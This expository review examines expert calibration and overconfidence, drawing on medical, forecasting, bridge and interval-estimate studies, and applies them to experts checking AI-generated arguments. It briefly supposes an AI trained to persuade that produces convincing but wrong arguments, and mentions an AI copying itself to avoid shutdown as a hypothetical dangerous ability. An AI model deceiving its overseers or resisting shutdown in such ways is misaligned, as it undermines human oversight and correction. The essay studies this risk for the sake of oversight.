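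Luck in the answers can also produce the hard-easy effect. Suppose the physician now always states 70% confidence, each diagnosis does have a 70% chance of being right, and the cases come in many sets of ten. About 15% of the sets will have nine or ten right answers, and another 15% will have five or fewer. A researcher who calls the first group easy and the second hard will find underconfidence on the easy sets and overconfidence on the hard ones, although the physician was perfectly calibrated throughout. Merkle's *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence* shows mathematically that almost any realistic judge will display the effect across a series of tests, even one whose confidence is perfectly calibrated on each question. Researchers therefore cannot tell how good a judge is from the effect alone.

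Luck of this kind cannot explain much of Meyer and colleagues' result. Their 118 physicians gave 236 answers to the harder cases, enough to limit chance variation in accuracy to a few percentage points.

### How the choice of cases matters

The choice of cases is a more serious concern. In a hypothetical group of 100 patients with fever, fatigue and aching shoulders, 64 have a common illness and 36 have something rarer. A physician who diagnoses the common illness in all of them with 64% confidence is perfectly calibrated. But if a researcher builds a hard case from one of the other 36, the same physician will be wrong with 64% confidence, and so will every colleague who reasons the same way. Meyer and colleagues' cases were not a random sample of patients, so this problem could affect their results.

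*Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research* (Juslin, Winman and Olsson, 2000) found signs of such an effect in studies of two-choice general-knowledge questions. It compared 95 sets of results from questions that researchers had selected, or had not clearly drawn at random, with 35 sets from questions sampled at random from a defined subject, such as pairs of countries. Average confidence was 73% in both groups. Accuracy was 64% on the selected questions and 72% on the random ones, so people showed almost no overconfidence on the random questions.

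Selected questions also tend to be harder, so Juslin and colleagues compared selected and random sets on which people were right 65% of the time. Overconfidence was 10 points on the selected questions and 5 on the random ones. In a smaller collection from their own laboratory, they also corrected for luck in the answers and for error at the ends of the confidence scale. The remaining hard–easy effect was too small to distinguish from zero. They urge caution about this last result because each correction depends on assumptions that could be wrong.

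Other researchers find that some overconfidence remains. Brenner and colleagues point to five sets of randomly sampled questions on which accuracy was 65% or lower. All five produced overconfidence, averaging 7 points. Budescu, Wallsten and Au (1997) developed a way to separate bias from random error and found clear overconfidence beyond what error would produce. Harvey (1997) also concluded in a review that some overconfidence remains even with better sampling. The overconfidence these researchers argue for is much smaller than 58 points.

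Juslin and colleagues excluded questions on which people had extensive professional experience, so their result does not directly apply to medicine. Brenner and colleagues cite a study in which physicians overestimated their patients' chances of pneumonia. Researchers could not have created that error by choosing trick questions. Physicians are therefore probably genuinely overconfident at times, but the two harder cases in Meyer and colleagues' study cannot show by how much.

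### Why unresponsive confidence gives poor warning

Whatever the cause, confidence that barely changes with difficulty is a poor warning of error. The physician in the invented example is right to be 64% sure of the diagnosis for each of the hundred patients, but that confidence does not help identify the 36 who have something else. Merkle defines this insensitivity to difficulty as average confidence varying less from one test to another than accuracy does, and adds that the definition describes the pattern without explaining it. Between Meyer and colleagues' easier and harder cases, accuracy fell by 49.5 points but confidence fell by only 8.

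In the dental study, low confidence was only a weak warning that a case was hard. Suppose a supervisor saw one participant's confidence in the easiest case and another's in the hardest, and guessed that the lower rating belonged to the hardest. The supervisor would be right roughly 59% of the time, against 50% by chance, assuming the ratings follow a bell curve with the reported averages and spread. Still, each extra point of confidence went with about 27% higher odds of being right, after Ali and colleagues adjusted for differences between cases and participants.

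How much harm this does depends on how often misleading cases occur. If they are rare, as they may be in ordinary practice, physicians can rely on typical patterns and do well on average. An expert checking AI arguments may meet misleading cases more often, because a system trained to produce convincing arguments could end up producing many that look right to the expert but are wrong. The effect would be much the same as if a researcher had chosen trick questions. This is an inference from the work on quizzes, and none of these medical studies tested it.

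People may estimate their accuracy more cautiously when asked about a whole batch of answers than when asked about each one. Brenner and colleagues recount a study in which psychology students answered 72% of questions correctly. Their average confidence in individual answers was 81%, but when the researcher asked what share they had got right overall, they estimated 63%. An expert who is sure of each of fifty checks might similarly admit to having missed something among them. However, the students' overall estimate was no more accurate than their average confidence, since both were off by nine percentage points.

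### Hard for everyone or outside one's specialty

Meyer and colleagues varied how hard the cases were for internists in general, whereas the conjecture concerns the edge of one expert's competence. A rheumatologist, who specialises in joint disease, might find the man with the painful shoulders routine, while a rare heart rhythm could defeat cardiologists even though it is central to their specialty.

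Hertwig and colleagues (2013) studied how accurately emergency physicians, internists and family practitioners diagnosed patients with vague complaints, and found signs that difficulty and specialty can have separate effects. Accuracy varied with the physician's specialty, but its link with the difficulty of the case was not statistically significant. More experienced clinicians were also somewhat less accurate. These findings are about accuracy, but the conjecture depends on whether confidence falls with it.

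To test whether physicians' confidence falls as far as their accuracy outside their specialty, researchers could give the same joint and heart cases to rheumatologists and cardiologists. Each case would be inside one group's specialty and outside the other's, so its general difficulty could not explain a difference between the groups.

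## Political and technical experts in forecasting tournaments

The psychologist Philip Tetlock made a similar comparison with political experts. Over almost twenty years, he asked them to forecast events inside and outside their specialties, and he published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). According to Tschoegl and Armstrong's *Review of Philip E. Tetlock, Expert political judgment* (2007), he recruited 284 people whose jobs included commenting or advising on political and economic trends, and by 2003 he had collected 82,361 forecasts.

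### Scoring the forecasts

A typical question offered three outcomes. In *Expert Political Judgment*, Collins gives the example of whether economic growth would be below 1.75%, above 3.25% or in between. Participants rated the likelihood of each outcome from 0 to 10, with the three ratings adding up to 10. Other accounts give a total of about 28,000 predictions, presumably because they count each question once instead of three times.

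Tetlock scored both calibration and resolution, which a Brier score combines. Tetlock and his co-authors show how to separate them in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*:

Brier score = calibration error + uncertainty − resolution

To find the calibration error, researchers group the forecasts by stated probability. For each group, they square the difference between that probability and the share of events that happened, then average the results. Resolution is the average squared difference between each group's share and the share across all forecasts, *b*. Uncertainty is *b*(1 − *b*), which depends only on the questions.

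The hypothetical engineer who answered twenty questions had a calibration error of 0.02, all of it from answers given at 90% confidence. Resolution was only 0.0025, because the engineer got 60% right in one group and 70% in the other, both close to the overall 65%. Uncertainty was 0.65 × 0.35 = 0.2275. The engineer's score is calibration error plus uncertainty minus resolution, or 0.02 + 0.2275 − 0.0025 = 0.245.

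Philip Tetlock says in Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'* that events his experts considered 90% likely happened about 70% of the time. The experts were overconfident at that level by about as much as the engineer.

Tschoegl and Armstrong report that the forecasts frequently did worse than giving each of the three outcomes an equal chance. Brier scores penalise overconfidence as well as lack of knowledge, so this result does not by itself show that experts know no more than dart-throwing chimpanzees, as some commentators concluded. Giving each outcome one chance in three gets a Brier score of 0.222. An expert who always puts 100% on one outcome and is right 60% of the time gets a worse score, 0.267, even though a random guesser would be right only 33% of the time. If the same expert put 60% on the favoured outcome and 20% on each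 of the others, the score would improve to 0.187.

### Specialists and well-informed outsiders

Specialists were at best slightly more accurate than well-informed people forecasting outside their own fields, and both groups did poorly compared with simple statistical rules. In Cato Unbound's *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (2011), Dan Gardner and Tetlock write that in politics and economics, knowing more than an attentive reader of good news coverage adds very little to forecasting accuracy. According to LeCompte's review of *Expert Political Judgment*, forecasters in general overestimated the chance of change, and specialists did so more than outsiders.

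In Tetlock's study, experts' accuracy hardly fell as they moved away from the centre of their field. This fits poorly with the conjecture, which assumes that they become less accurate.

The choice of questions may have hidden some of the specialists' knowledge. The economist Bryan Caplan (Econlib, 2007) objects that Tetlock's questions were too hard for experts, since he deliberately left out "dumb questions" that they would have found easy. Juslin and colleagues raised a similar concern about quizzes. The experts also had little reason to try their hardest. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) notes that Tetlock's study had no public winners or losers and promised participants anonymity. In a later tournament with real competition, the Good Judgment Project's forecasters showed very little overconfidence.

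The value of specialist knowledge also depends on the question. The paper on long-range forecasts scored predictions made in 1988 and 1997 about the following 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists in nuclear weapons were clearly better than the other participants at predicting which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers, with a Brier score of 0.034 against 0.057 (lower is better), but specialists in border disputes were no better than the others at predicting border changes (0.097 against 0.092).

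All of these groups had calibration errors of only 0.002 or 0.003. The nuclear specialists' advantage came almost entirely from resolution, as they were better at telling which countries would get the bomb. Long-range forecasts by specialists are therefore not always overconfident. However, the samples were small, with 15 nuclear specialists and 9 border specialists, and the events were rare. Since 65% of all judgments were zero, good calibration was easier than on questions with less predictable answers.

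### Experts committed to one big theory

Tetlock found that experts' style of thinking predicted their accuracy better than their education, experience or politics did. He described two styles, using terms from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. "Hedgehogs" explain events with one big theory and tend to be very confident in it. "Foxes" draw on many ideas and are less confident. *Foxes vs Hedgehogs*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, gives accuracy scores from Tetlock's book on a scale where the average expert scores zero and higher is better.

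| Forecaster or method | Accuracy score |
|---|---|
| Hedgehogs | −0.025 |
| Random guessing | −0.01 |
| Average expert | 0 |
| Foxes | 0.015 |
| Simple extrapolation of each case's past | 0.025 to 0.035 |
| More elaborate statistical models | 0.07 |

Foxes forecast better inside their own field than outside it, while hedgehogs forecast worse. LeCompte describes hedgehogs' long-range forecasts in their own field as notably weak. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues similarly report that experts with a strong need for closure, a trait they associate with hedgehogs, were especially likely to overestimate how much their longer-range forecasts in their own field beat chance.

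These results count against the simple claim that overconfidence peaks at the edge of competence. Long-range forecasting may itself be at that edge, as predicting the exact failure load was for the geotechnical engineers, because forecasters get little feedback on five-year predictions. But this cannot explain why hedgehogs did better on other people's subjects than on their own. Tetlock's explanation, in WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game*, is that such experts use their knowledge selectively to justify increasingly extreme predictions. If he is right, expertise can increase confidence without improving accuracy, and committed theorists may be most overconfident at the centre of their field.

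The conjecture would then need to distinguish between kinds of expert. Foxes were less accurate outside their field, as the conjecture predicts, but these accounts of the study do not show whether they were also less confident there. For hedgehogs, the greater danger may be an AI argument within their own specialty that supports their theory. Tetlock's study did not test this, because the experts made forecasts rather than checking arguments.

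### Forecasting AI progress

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) compared experts on threats to humanity with "superforecasters", people selected for their exceptional accuracy in earlier tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute, with which Tetlock is affiliated, ran it with 169 participants from June to October 2022. The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and gave prizes for good written reasoning.

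By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known. They included AI systems' results on three tests (MATH for competition mathematics, MMLU for knowledge of many subjects, and QuALITY for understanding long texts) and whether an AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the actual outcomes.

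| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score achieved on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score achieved on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score achieved on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The Olympiad result alone does not prove overconfidence, since an event given a 2.3% chance should still happen about once in 43 times. If the four outcomes were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would put the chance of all four happening at about 3 in 100,000. But they were not independent, because a single mistake about the speed of AI progress would affect all four forecasts. However closely the outcomes were linked, the chance of all four happening could not exceed the chance of the least likely one, which limits it to 2.3% using the superforecasters' probabilities and 8.6% using the experts'. Both groups were too sceptical,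 and the superforecasters were more sceptical than the experts.

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own domain were almost equally accurate, with no statistically significant differences between groups. The experts expected more change than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate. Both groups expected too much progress in climate technology. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. This resembles the specialists' tendency to overpredict change in Tetlock's earlier study.

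Both groups were far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public, but individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The institute attributes this to the many questions about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that moved slowly. The median of the participants' forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still did not beat the trend rule.

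Forecasters have since raised their expectations of AI, and may still be underestimating its progress. The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel repeatedly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and the public. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026 about a benchmark run by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. The benchmark measures the length of software tasks that an AI can complete with 80% success, where length is the time a human expert needs. The best result was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. For the end of 2026, the median expert predicted 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. On May 8, less than three weeks after the survey opened and before it closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which was already most of the growth that forecasters had expected over eight months.

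The same survey repeated a question from nine months earlier, which asked respondents to rate the size of AI's impact on society by 2040 on a ten-level scale. Superforecasters' average answer rose by 0.39 of a level and experts' by 0.20. Superforecasters had started lower and nearly caught up with the experts.

### Months of argument about the long run

The XPT also tested persuasion between the two groups, which disagreed most about the long-term danger from AI. The median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median AI expert gave 3%, according to Hadshar's summary of the tournament's AI forecasts, written with the institute. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that neither side materially changed the other's views, despite four months of discussion and incentives to share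 their best arguments.

The Forecasting Research Institute tried again in 2023 with 22 people who strongly disagreed about AI risk. Eleven were "concerned" experts, and eleven were "sceptics", nine of them superforecasters. They spent eight weeks reading, writing and talking by video, and the median sceptic put in 80 hours. Both groups estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, counting a permanent collapse of civilisation as well as extinction. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the institute's account of the project, reports that the concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20% and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

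The arguments probably changed participants' estimates even less than these figures suggest. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates attributed the change to growing attention to AI risk among policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4.

The sceptics' odds of catastrophe rose by a factor of about 1.2. In the first section's example, an expert who catches only 40% of errors and finds none in an argument should multiply the odds that it is sound by about 1.7. The sceptics' small shift therefore suggests that they either found what they considered mistakes or believed that even a sound argument would be only weak evidence about the outcome.

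### Overconfidence, reasonable disagreement or weak arguments

One possible explanation for the disagreement is that at least one group was overconfident and trusted its first answer too much. Well-calibrated forecasters can still disagree if they know different things, but these groups had weeks to share what they knew. The institute found that each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding is unlikely to be the main cause.

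Tetlock's earlier study illustrates such overconfidence by comparing how far experts changed their minds after an event with how far they should have, given their earlier views. Suppose an expert is 80% sure of a theory, and an event occurs that had a 20% chance if the theory is right and a 60% chance if a rival theory is right. By Bayes' rule, the expert's confidence in the theory should fall to 57%. LeCompte reports that when their forecasts were wrong, hedgehogs made only 19% of the required change, which in this example would leave them 76% sure. Foxes made 59% of it, which would leave them about 66% sure. When their forecasts were right, hedgehogs made 80% of the required change and foxes 60%.

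Researchers cannot apply this test to the dispute about AI risk, because nobody yet knows what will happen by 2100. They also cannot use track records to decide who should change their views, because XPT participants' accuracy on the 38 short-term questions had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risk.

Reasonable disagreement could also produce both the large gap and the small movement. Suppose five things must all happen for AI to cause a catastrophe. Someone who gives each a 76% chance, assuming the previous ones have happened, puts the risk of catastrophe at 25%, while someone who gives each a 25% chance puts it at 0.1%. If an argument then convinced the second person that one of the five was certain, their estimate would quadruple, but only to 0.4%, leaving the two people almost as far apart in percentage points as before.

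Some of the XPT's results fit this pattern. Among the superforecasters who also answered a survey after the tournament, the median tournament forecast for extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.225%. The median rose to 1% when they were asked to assume that AI able to replace human labour would exist by 2070, but this was still below the experts' 2% without that assumption. So superforecasters could accept a large part of the experts' case and still disagree with them about the risk.

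The arguments may also have been too weak to justify a larger change. The concerned participants put more weight on theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics doubted that such arguments help in forecasting. The sceptics said that demonstrations of dangerous abilities, such as an AI copying itself and avoiding shutdown, would change their minds. This standard is reasonable if theoretical arguments have a poor record, but it makes an expert hard to persuade with a correct argument about something that has not happened yet.

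All three explanations fit the results, and each could be true of different participants. The 2023 project also recruited people because they disagreed strongly, so they may have been harder to persuade than most experts.

Experts who already held a view were hard to persuade. This fits the idea that confidence in one's answer protects against persuasion, and it limits the conjecture to cases where the expert has no firm view or already leans towards the AI's conclusion. It does not show that experts resist wrong arguments better than right ones, since nobody knows which side was wrong overall. On the four AI questions settled so far, the experts were closer to the truth, so superforecasters who discounted the experts' forecasts would have lost accuracy.

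### When detailed stories sway experts

Tetlock's study also found conditions in which experts were easy to sway. In one set of exercises, he asked participants to imagine different futures. According to LeCompte, imagining a scenario made it seem more likely. The effect was stronger for specialists than for outsiders, and it grew as the scenarios became more detailed. For example, an expert might give a country a 30% chance of breaking up, then consider a breakup by coup, civil war or referendum and give each a 20% chance. The total has doubled to 60%, although the expert has learned nothing new.

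Imagining scenarios swayed foxes more than hedgehogs, and limited evidence suggests that it made the foxes' forecasts less accurate. Hedgehogs tended to dismiss scenarios that did not fit their theory. When Tetlock pointed out that their probabilities did not add up to 1, hedgehogs moved back towards their original forecasts, while foxes moved towards the ones they had given after imagining the scenarios. The open-mindedness that usually made foxes better forecasters also made them easier to sway with a vivid story.

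In the exercises, unlike in the debates about AI risk, no opponent was trying to change a forecast that the expert had publicly defended. An LLM can produce many detailed scenarios, and an expert who asks for one may see it more as help with thinking than as an argument to resist. Tetlock's participants worked without LLMs, but their results suggest that a record of good forecasting may offer little protection against a plausible, detailed story, even in the expert's own field.

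## Professionals judging matters outside their own field

Tetlock's specialists were barely more accurate than well-informed outsiders, so it is hard to see from his study how confidence changes when people know less. *Overconfidence in interval estimates* (McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv, 2008) compared two groups with clearly different knowledge, 43 information technology (IT) professionals and 92 undergraduates at the University of California, San Diego (UCSD). The professionals, most of them in California, came from start-ups and large firms such as IBM and Hewlett-Packard. Everyone gave 90% ranges for the same 40 figures, 20 about the IT industry and 20 about the university, so each group was expert on half of the questions and novice on the other half.

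Simply comparing professionals with students would confuse the effects of expertise with those of age, education and habitual caution. In this design, a group that tends to give wide ranges will do so on both subjects, so only a difference between the groups that reverses when the subject changes counts as an effect of expertise.

Half of the questions asked for a percentage, such as Apple's share of the world market for operating systems (1.43%), and half asked for a quantity, such as the number of undergraduates at UCSD (17,505). The instructions told participants to expect about four misses in 40.

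| Hit rate for 90% ranges | Own subject | Other group's subject |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage questions | 44% | 41% |
| Quantity questions | 43% | 36% |

The three-point difference on the percentage questions could have been chance, but the seven-point difference on the quantity questions was too large for that. McKenzie and colleagues suspect that the size of the IT figures caused the larger difference. The true answers averaged more than 27 billion for the IT quantities and about 12,000 for the university ones, and the students, who probably had little feel for billions, gave ranges that were much too narrow. The researchers expect this result to be the exception, because expertise made no clear difference on the percentage questions, where the true answers were similar for the two subjects.

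People were therefore overconfident by 46 or 47 points on their own subject and by 49 or 54 points on the other. One premise of the conjecture is that overconfidence grows as people leave the centre of their field, and here it grew only slightly. However, few IT professionals have to estimate how many Americans bank online, and few students need to know what share of freshmen fail to return for a second year, so both groups may have been some way from the centre of their field even on their own subject.

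### Why knowing more did not improve calibration

The experts did know more, since the midpoints of their ranges were closer to the truth on both kinds of question. That alone would have raised their hit rate, but on the percentage questions their ranges were also narrower, which lowered it, and the two effects roughly cancelled.

A simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose the midpoints of a person's ranges scatter around the true values in a bell curve with standard deviation *σ*, and each range extends a distance *h* on either side of its midpoint. Then

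hit rate = 2Φ(*h*/*σ*) − 1

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve lying below a given point. The hit rate depends only on the ratio of *h* to *σ*, so halving both leaves it unchanged. The figures in this table are invented and in percentage points.

| Person | Typical error (*σ*) | Full width of range (2*h*) | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 20 | 24 | 45% |
| Expert who halves the width | 10 | 12 | 45% |
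| Expert who keeps the novice's width | 10 | 24 | 77% |
| Well-calibrated expert | 10 | 33 | 90% |

To be well calibrated, the expert in the example would have to give wider ranges than the novice does, despite knowing twice as much. Few people would find that natural, and it might make the expert look ignorant.

People also like narrow ranges because they are more useful. McKenzie and colleagues give the example of two estimates of a house's price, $480,000 to $520,000 and $200,000 to $800,000. If the house sells for $525,000, only the second estimate is right, but many people would still prefer the first. Yaniv and Foster, in *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation*, similarly argue that researchers should judge estimates partly by how well they serve the people who receive them. Listeners can see immediately how narrow a range is, but they may never learn how often such ranges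 are right.

In a second experiment, 136 other UCSD students looked at the percentage questions and predicted how the two groups had done. They expected hit rates of 75% for experts and 48% for novices, which was nearly right for novices but 31 points too high for experts. They correctly predicted that the experts' ranges would be narrower and better centred. They were also almost as optimistic about fellow students answering questions on UCSD as about IT professionals answering questions on IT. McKenzie and colleagues take this as a sign that experts overrate their own calibration too, although nobody asked the original participants to estimate their hit rates.

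Earlier studies found similar results. Professionals in advertising, oil and money management gave ranges that should have contained the true value 90 or 95% of the time, but did so only 40 to 60% of the time. Professional and amateur forecasters of exchange rates did equally badly, at 40 to 56% for 90% ranges. Auditors who estimated account balances did much better, at 93% for 98% ranges, but the researchers had first trained them in detail on how to state probabilities.

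### How sure experts are when they are wrong

A person who asks an expert to check an argument mainly needs to know how confident the expert will be when wrong. *Metaknowledge of Experts Versus Nonexperts* (Han and Dunning, 2024) compared experts with non-experts in climate science, psychological statistics and investment. The experts were less overconfident overall and more confident in their correct answers, but when they were wrong, they were at least as confident as the non-experts. Like the non-experts, they also had low resolution, meaning that their confidence was a poor guide to which of their answers were right.

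An expert can easily be less overconfident than a non-expert overall but more confident when wrong. Suppose an expert gets 80 of 100 questions right and is on average 85% confident in the right answers and 75% confident in the wrong ones. The expert's average confidence is 83%, only three points above their accuracy. A non-expert who gets 50 right and is 70% confident in every answer is overconfident by 20 points. The expert is far better calibrated, but is 75% confident in their wrong answers, compared with 70% for the non-expert.

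Han and Dunning's experts were answering questions on their own subjects, so this result is a reason for caution at the centre of a field as well as at its edge. Because it concerns experts' confidence in their answers, it is only indirect evidence about their confidence in their checking.

Studies of "overclaiming", in which people say they know things that do not exist, come a little closer to measuring checking, because a person who claims to recognise an invented term has failed to notice that something is wrong with it. *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds* (Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning, 2015) found that the more people thought they knew about finance, the more often they claimed to know invented financial concepts, regardless of their actual knowledge. The link was specific to the subject, with people who thought they knew a lot about biology overclaiming in biology.

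In a further experiment, the researchers warned people that some of the terms were fictitious. The warning did not weaken the link between self-rated knowledge and overclaiming, as it should have if self-described experts merely wanted to keep up appearances. In another experiment, raising people's opinion of their own knowledge of geography led them to claim to know more places that do not exist, so a feeling of expertise can cause overclaiming.

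The same researchers later separated self-rated expertise from actual expertise. In *Does expertise protect against overclaiming false knowledge?*, Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning (2024) pooled 17 of their studies, compared experts with novices in medicine and developmental psychology, and ran an experiment that manipulated expertise. People who knew more about a subject overclaimed less. The effect was modest, but it was strongest among people who considered themselves experts, who are otherwise the most prone to overclaim.

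The worst combination is therefore to feel like an expert without being one, which the conjecture predicts will happen at the edge of people's competence. A virologist, for example, might rate their knowledge of biology highly and then meet a claim about plant genetics. If they apply that rating to everything called biology, they will be prone to false recognition in the parts they have never studied. Atir and colleagues did not measure which parts of a subject people knew, so their results support the mechanism but do not test it at the edge of people's competence.

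They also found that knowledgeable people recognised real terms more automatically, while less knowledgeable people deliberated more, which may have given them a false sense of familiarity. If so, telling a reviewer to think harder about an unfamiliar step may not be enough.

### Why professionals struggle to see where their skill ends

Daniel Kahneman had spent his career documenting errors of judgment and Gary Klein had studied the successes of firefighters and nurses, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) the two psychologists agreed on when to trust a professional's intuition. The environment must contain reliable signs of what is happening or about to happen, and the person must have had enough practice and feedback to learn them. A burning building usually gives some sign before it collapses, so an experienced fire commander can learn to sense danger. Traders cannot learn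 to predict share prices in the same way, because public information gives almost no sign of whether a price will rise. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, later described a clear consensus that intuitive expertise emerges only under conditions that researchers can specify.

A profession usually includes some tasks that meet these conditions and some that do not. Kahneman and Klein call this "fractionated expertise" and consider it the rule. Auditors may be good at judging accounts receivable but much worse at spotting fraud. Weather forecasters predict temperature and rain better than hail. A financial analyst may be skilled at judging whether a company will do well commercially but not at judging whether its shares are underpriced, even though both judgments draw on the same knowledge of the company.

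The boundary of a person's expertise is hard to see because an unskilled intuition feels the same as a skilled one. When a single answer comes to mind, the person can't tell from the experience whether it came from long practice or a rough mental shortcut. People's confidence often depends much more on how well the information fits together than on how good it is. Several sources that share one error can therefore reassure a reader, much as agreement among colleagues could have misled an engineer at Ballina.

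A familiar sign can mean the opposite in a neighbouring field. Nurses in neonatal intensive care can recognise life-threatening infections in babies before blood tests confirm them, and some of the signs they use are the opposite of those in adults. An experienced nurse who moved from an adult ward might confidently misread such a sign. This is an inference, since the researchers studied nurses who already worked with babies.

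In Klein's experience, weather forecasters, engineers and logistics specialists usually resist requests to judge matters outside their competence. Structural engineers, for example, know when a question should go to a chemical engineer, or to a structural engineer who works with other materials. Kahneman and Klein suggest that standard methods, clear feedback and direct consequences for error make people in these professions aware of their limits.

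The load tests complicate this view, because the experts at the Boston embankment gave ranges that were too narrow on a question within their own profession. An engineer can decline a question that clearly belongs to another specialist, but no similar sign marks the hard questions within the engineer's own specialty. An AI argument may also move from one specialty to another partway through, with no clear sign of the change.

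Academic disciplines also seem to differ in how much their members think they know. In *Experts' and Novices' Perception of Ignorance and Knowledge in Different Research Disciplines*, historians and psychologists put their knowledge of their discipline at 26% and 29% on average, while physicists and medical researchers or students put theirs at 13% and 16%. Because these are self-ratings with no test of actual knowledge, either pair could be better calibrated.

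### Feedback for bridge players and weather forecasters

Weather forecasters are the standard example of well-calibrated professionals, and expert bridge players are often mentioned too. *Overconfidence over the lifespan* cites a 1977 study of forecasters by Murphy and Winkler and a 1987 study of bridge players by Keren as evidence that a lot of practice with immediate, unambiguous feedback can reduce overconfidence. It adds that life rarely provides such feedback and some kinds of experience raise confidence without improving accuracy.

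Feedback has to be frequent because calibration is hard to judge from a few results. Suppose a forecaster's 90% predictions come true only 70% of the time. After ten of them, there is about a 15% chance of seeing no more than one miss, the number expected from a well-calibrated forecaster. After 100, the forecaster should have seen about 30 misses instead of ten, and the chance of seeing 15 or fewer is below one in a thousand. Daily rain forecasts produce 100 results in just over three months, while someone who makes one five-year political forecast a month waits five years for the first result and more than eight more years for the hundredth.

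Quick feedback also helps, because a forecaster who learns the result the next day still remembers the reasons for the forecast and can see which were misleading.

Even frequent and rapid results may not be enough for good calibration. Krawczyk and Wilamowski (2022), in *Calibration and incentives*, repeated Keren's task with 190 amateurs at four bridge tournaments in Warsaw. In bridge, two pairs of players bid in an auction, which commits one player, the declarer, to winning a certain number of rounds. After each auction, before the first card was played, the players privately wrote down the probability that the declarer would succeed. They made 2,318 predictions and learned each outcome within minutes.

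The amateurs were poorly calibrated at both ends of the scale. Declarers succeeded in about 40% of the contracts that the amateurs had called impossible or very unlikely, and in only about 75% of those they had called certain or almost certain. The predictions were somewhat informative, since success became more common as the stated probability rose, but the amateurs treated their knowledge as much more decisive than it was.

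Paying players for accurate predictions made no detectable difference. At two tournaments, three randomly chosen players received 100 złoty each (about 23 euros) whatever they had predicted. At the other two, the three winners received up to 200 złoty depending on their Brier scores. Krawczyk and Wilamowski note that the sums may have been too small, or that the players may already have been trying to predict well. Wishful thinking does not seem to explain the errors, because declarers and their opponents gave similar probabilities although they wanted opposite outcomes.

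Bridge players constantly think about whether a contract will succeed, but they rarely put an exact probability on it and never say it aloud before the end of play. Without a record, a player who felt "almost sure" and lost can blame bad luck each time. Weather forecasters usually have years of experience stating numerical probabilities, which anyone can later compare with the weather. This difference may explain why playing thousands of hands does not make an amateur well calibrated, though Krawczyk and Wilamowski did not compare players who kept records with those who did not.

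Feedback also improves calibration only on the task it comes from. Hail is much rarer than rain, so a forecaster gets fewer chances to learn its signs, and a good record on rain doesn't show that the forecaster is well calibrated on hail.

Some feedback is misleading. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to predict which patients on a ward would develop typhoid. He examined patients by feeling their tongues and did not wash his hands in between, so he infected them himself, and each new case seemed to confirm his skill.

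Experts who check arguments get feedback with a milder form of this fault, because they see every error they catch but few of those they miss. Suppose an expert reviews arguments containing 100 errors, catches 40, and later learns of only three of the 60 they missed. They appear to have caught 40 of 43 errors, or 93%, while the true rate is 40%. An honest and attentive expert could conclude from this record that very little gets past them. The record is likely to be more flattering at the edge of a field, where the expert works less often and may not hear what happened next, than at the centre, where other people may soon use the result and discover what the expert missed. None of these studies measured how often reviewers learn of their misses, but the arithmetic gives a reason to expect more overconfidence in checking than in forecasting.

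### An empty lecture

Fluent arguments are also harder to check, because the person checking them has to separate how well something is expressed from whether it is right. The best-known demonstration is the "Dr. Fox" lecture, which Naftulin, Ware and Donnelly published in 1973. According to *The Dr. Fox Effect* (Knight, 1977), they wanted to test whether an impressive enough lecture could leave experienced students satisfied that they had learned something even if its content was irrelevant, contradictory and meaningless.

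Armstrong (1980) describes a study in which researchers hired a distinguished-looking, authoritative-sounding actor, gave him an impressive invented biography, and had him lecture on "Mathematical Game Theory as Applied to Physician Education". The lecture was an hour of double talk, false logic, contradictions and irrelevant jokes, with half an hour for discussion. Over three occasions, 55 people attended, including psychiatrists, psychologists, social workers, educators and administrators. In a questionnaire afterwards they rated the talk as clear and stimulating, and none realised it was nonsense.

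The subject was well chosen because it was only partly within the audience's expertise. People who train clinicians know a good deal about physician education, but most probably knew little game theory. They could recognise the setting and purpose of the talk but couldn't check its method.

However, the lecture is weak evidence of false assent. All 55 people heard an empty talk, so their ratings do not show how much higher they would have rated a sound one. A questionnaire about whether a speaker was clear and stimulating also mostly measures delivery, and a lively actor may well have deserved good marks for that.

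Peer and Babad (2014), in *The Doctor Fox research (1973) rerevisited*, showed the original video to several groups of students. They tested whether the good ratings came from a habit of agreeing with questionnaires, from unfamiliarity with the subject or from the speaker's supposed fame. Every group rated the lecture favourably. The students had enjoyed it, but when Peer and Babad asked them directly, they did not think they had learned anything.

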